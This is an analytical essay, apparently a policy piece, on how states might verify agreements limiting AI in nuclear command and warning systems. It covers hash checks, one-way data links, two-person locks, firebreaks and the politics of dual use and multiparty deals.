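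Another method checks the model's answers. A customer sends questions to a company that claims to run a certain language model, then compares the answers with those from a trusted copy. The comparison is difficult because small differences in computation can change the output. In one test that *DiFR* (2025) cites, a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different responses. The method in *DiFR* allows for such variation and can almost always detect a compressed version of a model from about 300 tokens, or word fragments. A defence ministry could use it to check that a contractor had not altered an approved model, but a rival government would first need a copy of the model, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to hand over.

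Much of the remaining research is at the design stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that auditors could later demand the underlying data. They have not built a demonstration device, but expect that developing one would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices attached to AI chips could verify how a military drone makes decisions. But the drone's owner could stop the verification at any moment, and the report leaves open whether arms control commitments can be turned into rules that a device can check.

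The best case for optimism is Baker's (2023) argument, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement would be no harder than the verification states have managed in nuclear arms control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Both arguments are strongest for the development of advanced models, which can require thousands of specialized chips in large buildings. But a model that merges warning data might run on a single processor in a bunker, where physical access is hardest to get.

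### The secrecy of command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is among the most closely guarded parts of any military, and it is large. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), some estimates put the US system at more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, so inspecting a few of them would leave most unchecked.

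Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, summarized in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argues that many arms treaties fail for this reason. If the United States let China test its missile-warning filter, for example, Chinese engineers might discover which launches it misses. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI makes this trade-off worse, because the tools that help inspectors find violations also help them infer secrets from the same data. Su and colleagues consider the access needed to verify AI in nuclear systems "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes".

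A legal right to inspect might not help much either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever conducted one.

Nuclear specialists have worked on a similar problem with warheads. In the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, some 30 countries and the European Union study how inspectors could confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead without learning its design. One technique uses an instrument that measures the warhead but displays only a yes-or-no result. A sealed computer could similarly run test cases on a secret model and report only whether it passed. But the model's owner could prepare it for those tests, or install a different model afterwards.

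### Technical checks

Inspectors can learn something about a secret system by examining its connections to other systems, without seeing its software. The simplest thing to check is physical isolation, such as the air gap that the Future of Life Institute proposed between advisory and launch systems. An inspector could confirm the gap by tracing cables and checking for radio links, but this would not stop someone from carrying an infected file across on a memory stick, or show whether the officer who typed the order had exercised any judgement.

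A one-way data link carries information in only one direction. An optical version has a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so the hardware cannot send anything back. Warning data could reach a commander's screen through such a link, but a hacker who took over the screen could not use the link to reach the sensors. Inspectors could check the hardware at both ends. The direction matters because a one-way link from planning software to the launch system would still let the software send an order. A one-way link also would not block false data.

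Two-person locks protect the last step in the chain. A circuit stays open until two people turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. This shows that neither one person nor the software alone can complete the order, provided the keys physically close the circuit rather than send a request to a computer. Codes stored in a computer's memory are another weak point. *Arms Control Opportunities from Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command* (Forden, 2019) explores chips whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a key, so the computer need not store one. Neither measure guarantees that the two people have independent information.

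In theory, a rival state could hold one of the keys to a nuclear command system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses proposals in which several parties must approve an AI training run, but notes that nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens if one party does not respond. In a nuclear command system, a rival could block retaliation by not responding, so no state could accept the arrangement without giving up its deterrent.

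Pugwash also suggests restrictions on "silent software updates". To let a rival check for them, a state could use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file does. The state would combine the approved software with a secret random number and give its rival only the hash of the result. The random number prevents the rival from testing guesses about which commercial software the state uses. The state would announce a new hash after every authorized update. At an inspection, the installed software and the random number would have to produce the latest hash.

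Matching hashes would prove that the software had not changed without notice, but not what it does or how well it works. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy way to read the installed file, because a computer that had been tampered with could report the old hash. A model that keeps learning would fail the check immediately, so the state would have to freeze it between updates. Announcing an urgent repair might alert a rival to a weakness it could exploit. Delaying the report would reduce that danger but leave time to cheat.

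The Arms Control Association, a partner in the Firebreaks project, calls for technical talks on the automated barriers it proposes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). These "firebreaks" in command systems would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. For example, one could stop a cyber agent as soon as it entered a network on a list of nuclear systems. Militaries would probably resist a firebreak that could block a president's valid order, because it might fail when they needed it most, or an enemy might learn to trigger it.

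Under another Pugwash proposal, states would be more open about which functions they use AI for, which requires no access. A report contains only what a government is willing to disclose, but foreign intelligence agencies, journalists and the government's own officials would have claims to check. Independent audits could go further if the auditors had security clearances and did not work for the command they examined. They could inspect the code and test the officers who use it. Their findings might satisfy a parliament, but a rival would have to trust auditors chosen by the other side.

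### Entanglement and dual use

A limit on AI in nuclear systems would also affect conventional forces, because both use the same satellites and other sensors. The overlap is partly deliberate. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association.

A limit on AI in nuclear forces could restrict missile defence in a conventional war if it covered every system those forces share with conventional ones. If it exempted shared systems, much of the American warning network could fall outside it. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

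*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Hickey, whose more constructive lesson from the INF Treaty is that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish. A military could give its nuclear commanders separate computers and apply the limits only where data from shared sensors enter those computers. But separate systems cost more and could help an enemy identify the nuclear network. States could instead agree not to attack each other's command systems, another option on Pugwash's list. This would reduce the danger without requiring states to separate permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

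### The hope of military advantage

Armed forces want AI because they think it will help them win or avoid losing. The American commander who spoke of integration also said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and improve deterrence. Su and colleagues add that states that see themselves at a disadvantage may accept the risks of AI to catch up. Even a state with no firm plans for AI has a reason to delay talks, because it does not yet know which uses it would regret giving up.

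AI may offer less advantage in nuclear command than elsewhere. Pugwash points out that officers could lose any time gained from faster analysis by having to check the results. An automatic launch order offers little to a state that is confident its leaders and weapons would survive an attack. These are good reasons to expect some restraint in using AI for decisions on nuclear use.

States have much weaker incentives to limit AI that tracks submarines or mobile launchers. A state that mastered this could threaten its rival's ability to retaliate, and would have little reason to stop. The limits that states would accept most readily therefore do the least to reduce the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, which drives them to build more weapons.

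### Unequal forces and several parties

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reciprocal limits because their arsenals were roughly equal. Today a restriction that suits one nuclear power may endanger another. A country with a few dozen launchers relies more on keeping their locations secret than one with hundreds, so disclosing the same information about its command network could harm it more. Nuclear powers also have different incentives to automate. ChinaTalk describes part of its discussion as covering why the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, "but Russia does".

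The number of parties makes limits harder to agree and verify. Three states have three bilateral relationships, five have ten and nine have 36. These relationships don't all matter equally, but they are connected. If the United States keeps an AI warning system because of Russia, China may want one too, and India may then respond to China and Pakistan to India. Su and colleagues note that the P5 may also fear that limits agreed among themselves would put them at a disadvantage against the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT.

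A promise that only people will issue launch orders avoids much of this problem because it does not depend on the size of an arsenal. North Korea and the United States could make the same promise without either country revealing how many weapons it has. Two or three states could also start and let others join later, as long as none of them needed the absent states to comply first. That condition would be hard to meet for limits on AI in tracking or early warning.

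### Is this area riper for agreement than others?

Perry World House suggests there may be more potential for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear issues. China refuses to discuss limits on its warheads, and the Trump administration opposes broad international rules on AI. But governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own. Perry World House is starting a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

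Its point that armed forces are slow to absorb new technology is persuasive for a satellite or a launch system, but less so for a commercial language model, which a contractor might replace over a weekend. Slow adoption could also encourage governments to wait until they know what they want.

The opposing view is that states can exchange promises but will have no way to check them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues consider risk reduction and confidence-building the most feasible course, and suggest that political commitments and multilateral agreements might follow. Pugwash accepts that verification is difficult but argues that this should not delay agreement on core norms, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association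 would ideally like a binding commitment to human control.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for a binding promise without inspection, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret weapons programme. Secretly automating a launch order would probably offer less military benefit than a secret weapon, although it might still reassure a leader who feared a surprise attack. An unverified promise not to automate launch orders is therefore more credible than one about software used to hunt submarines.

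Perry World House is more convincing about the final launch order, and the sceptics are more convincing about AI in warning and advice. But difficulties with verification do not explain why the five recognized nuclear powers still have no common pledge. Russia reportedly opposed the language on human control at the 2026 NPT conference, even though that language would not have given inspectors access to anyone's command system.
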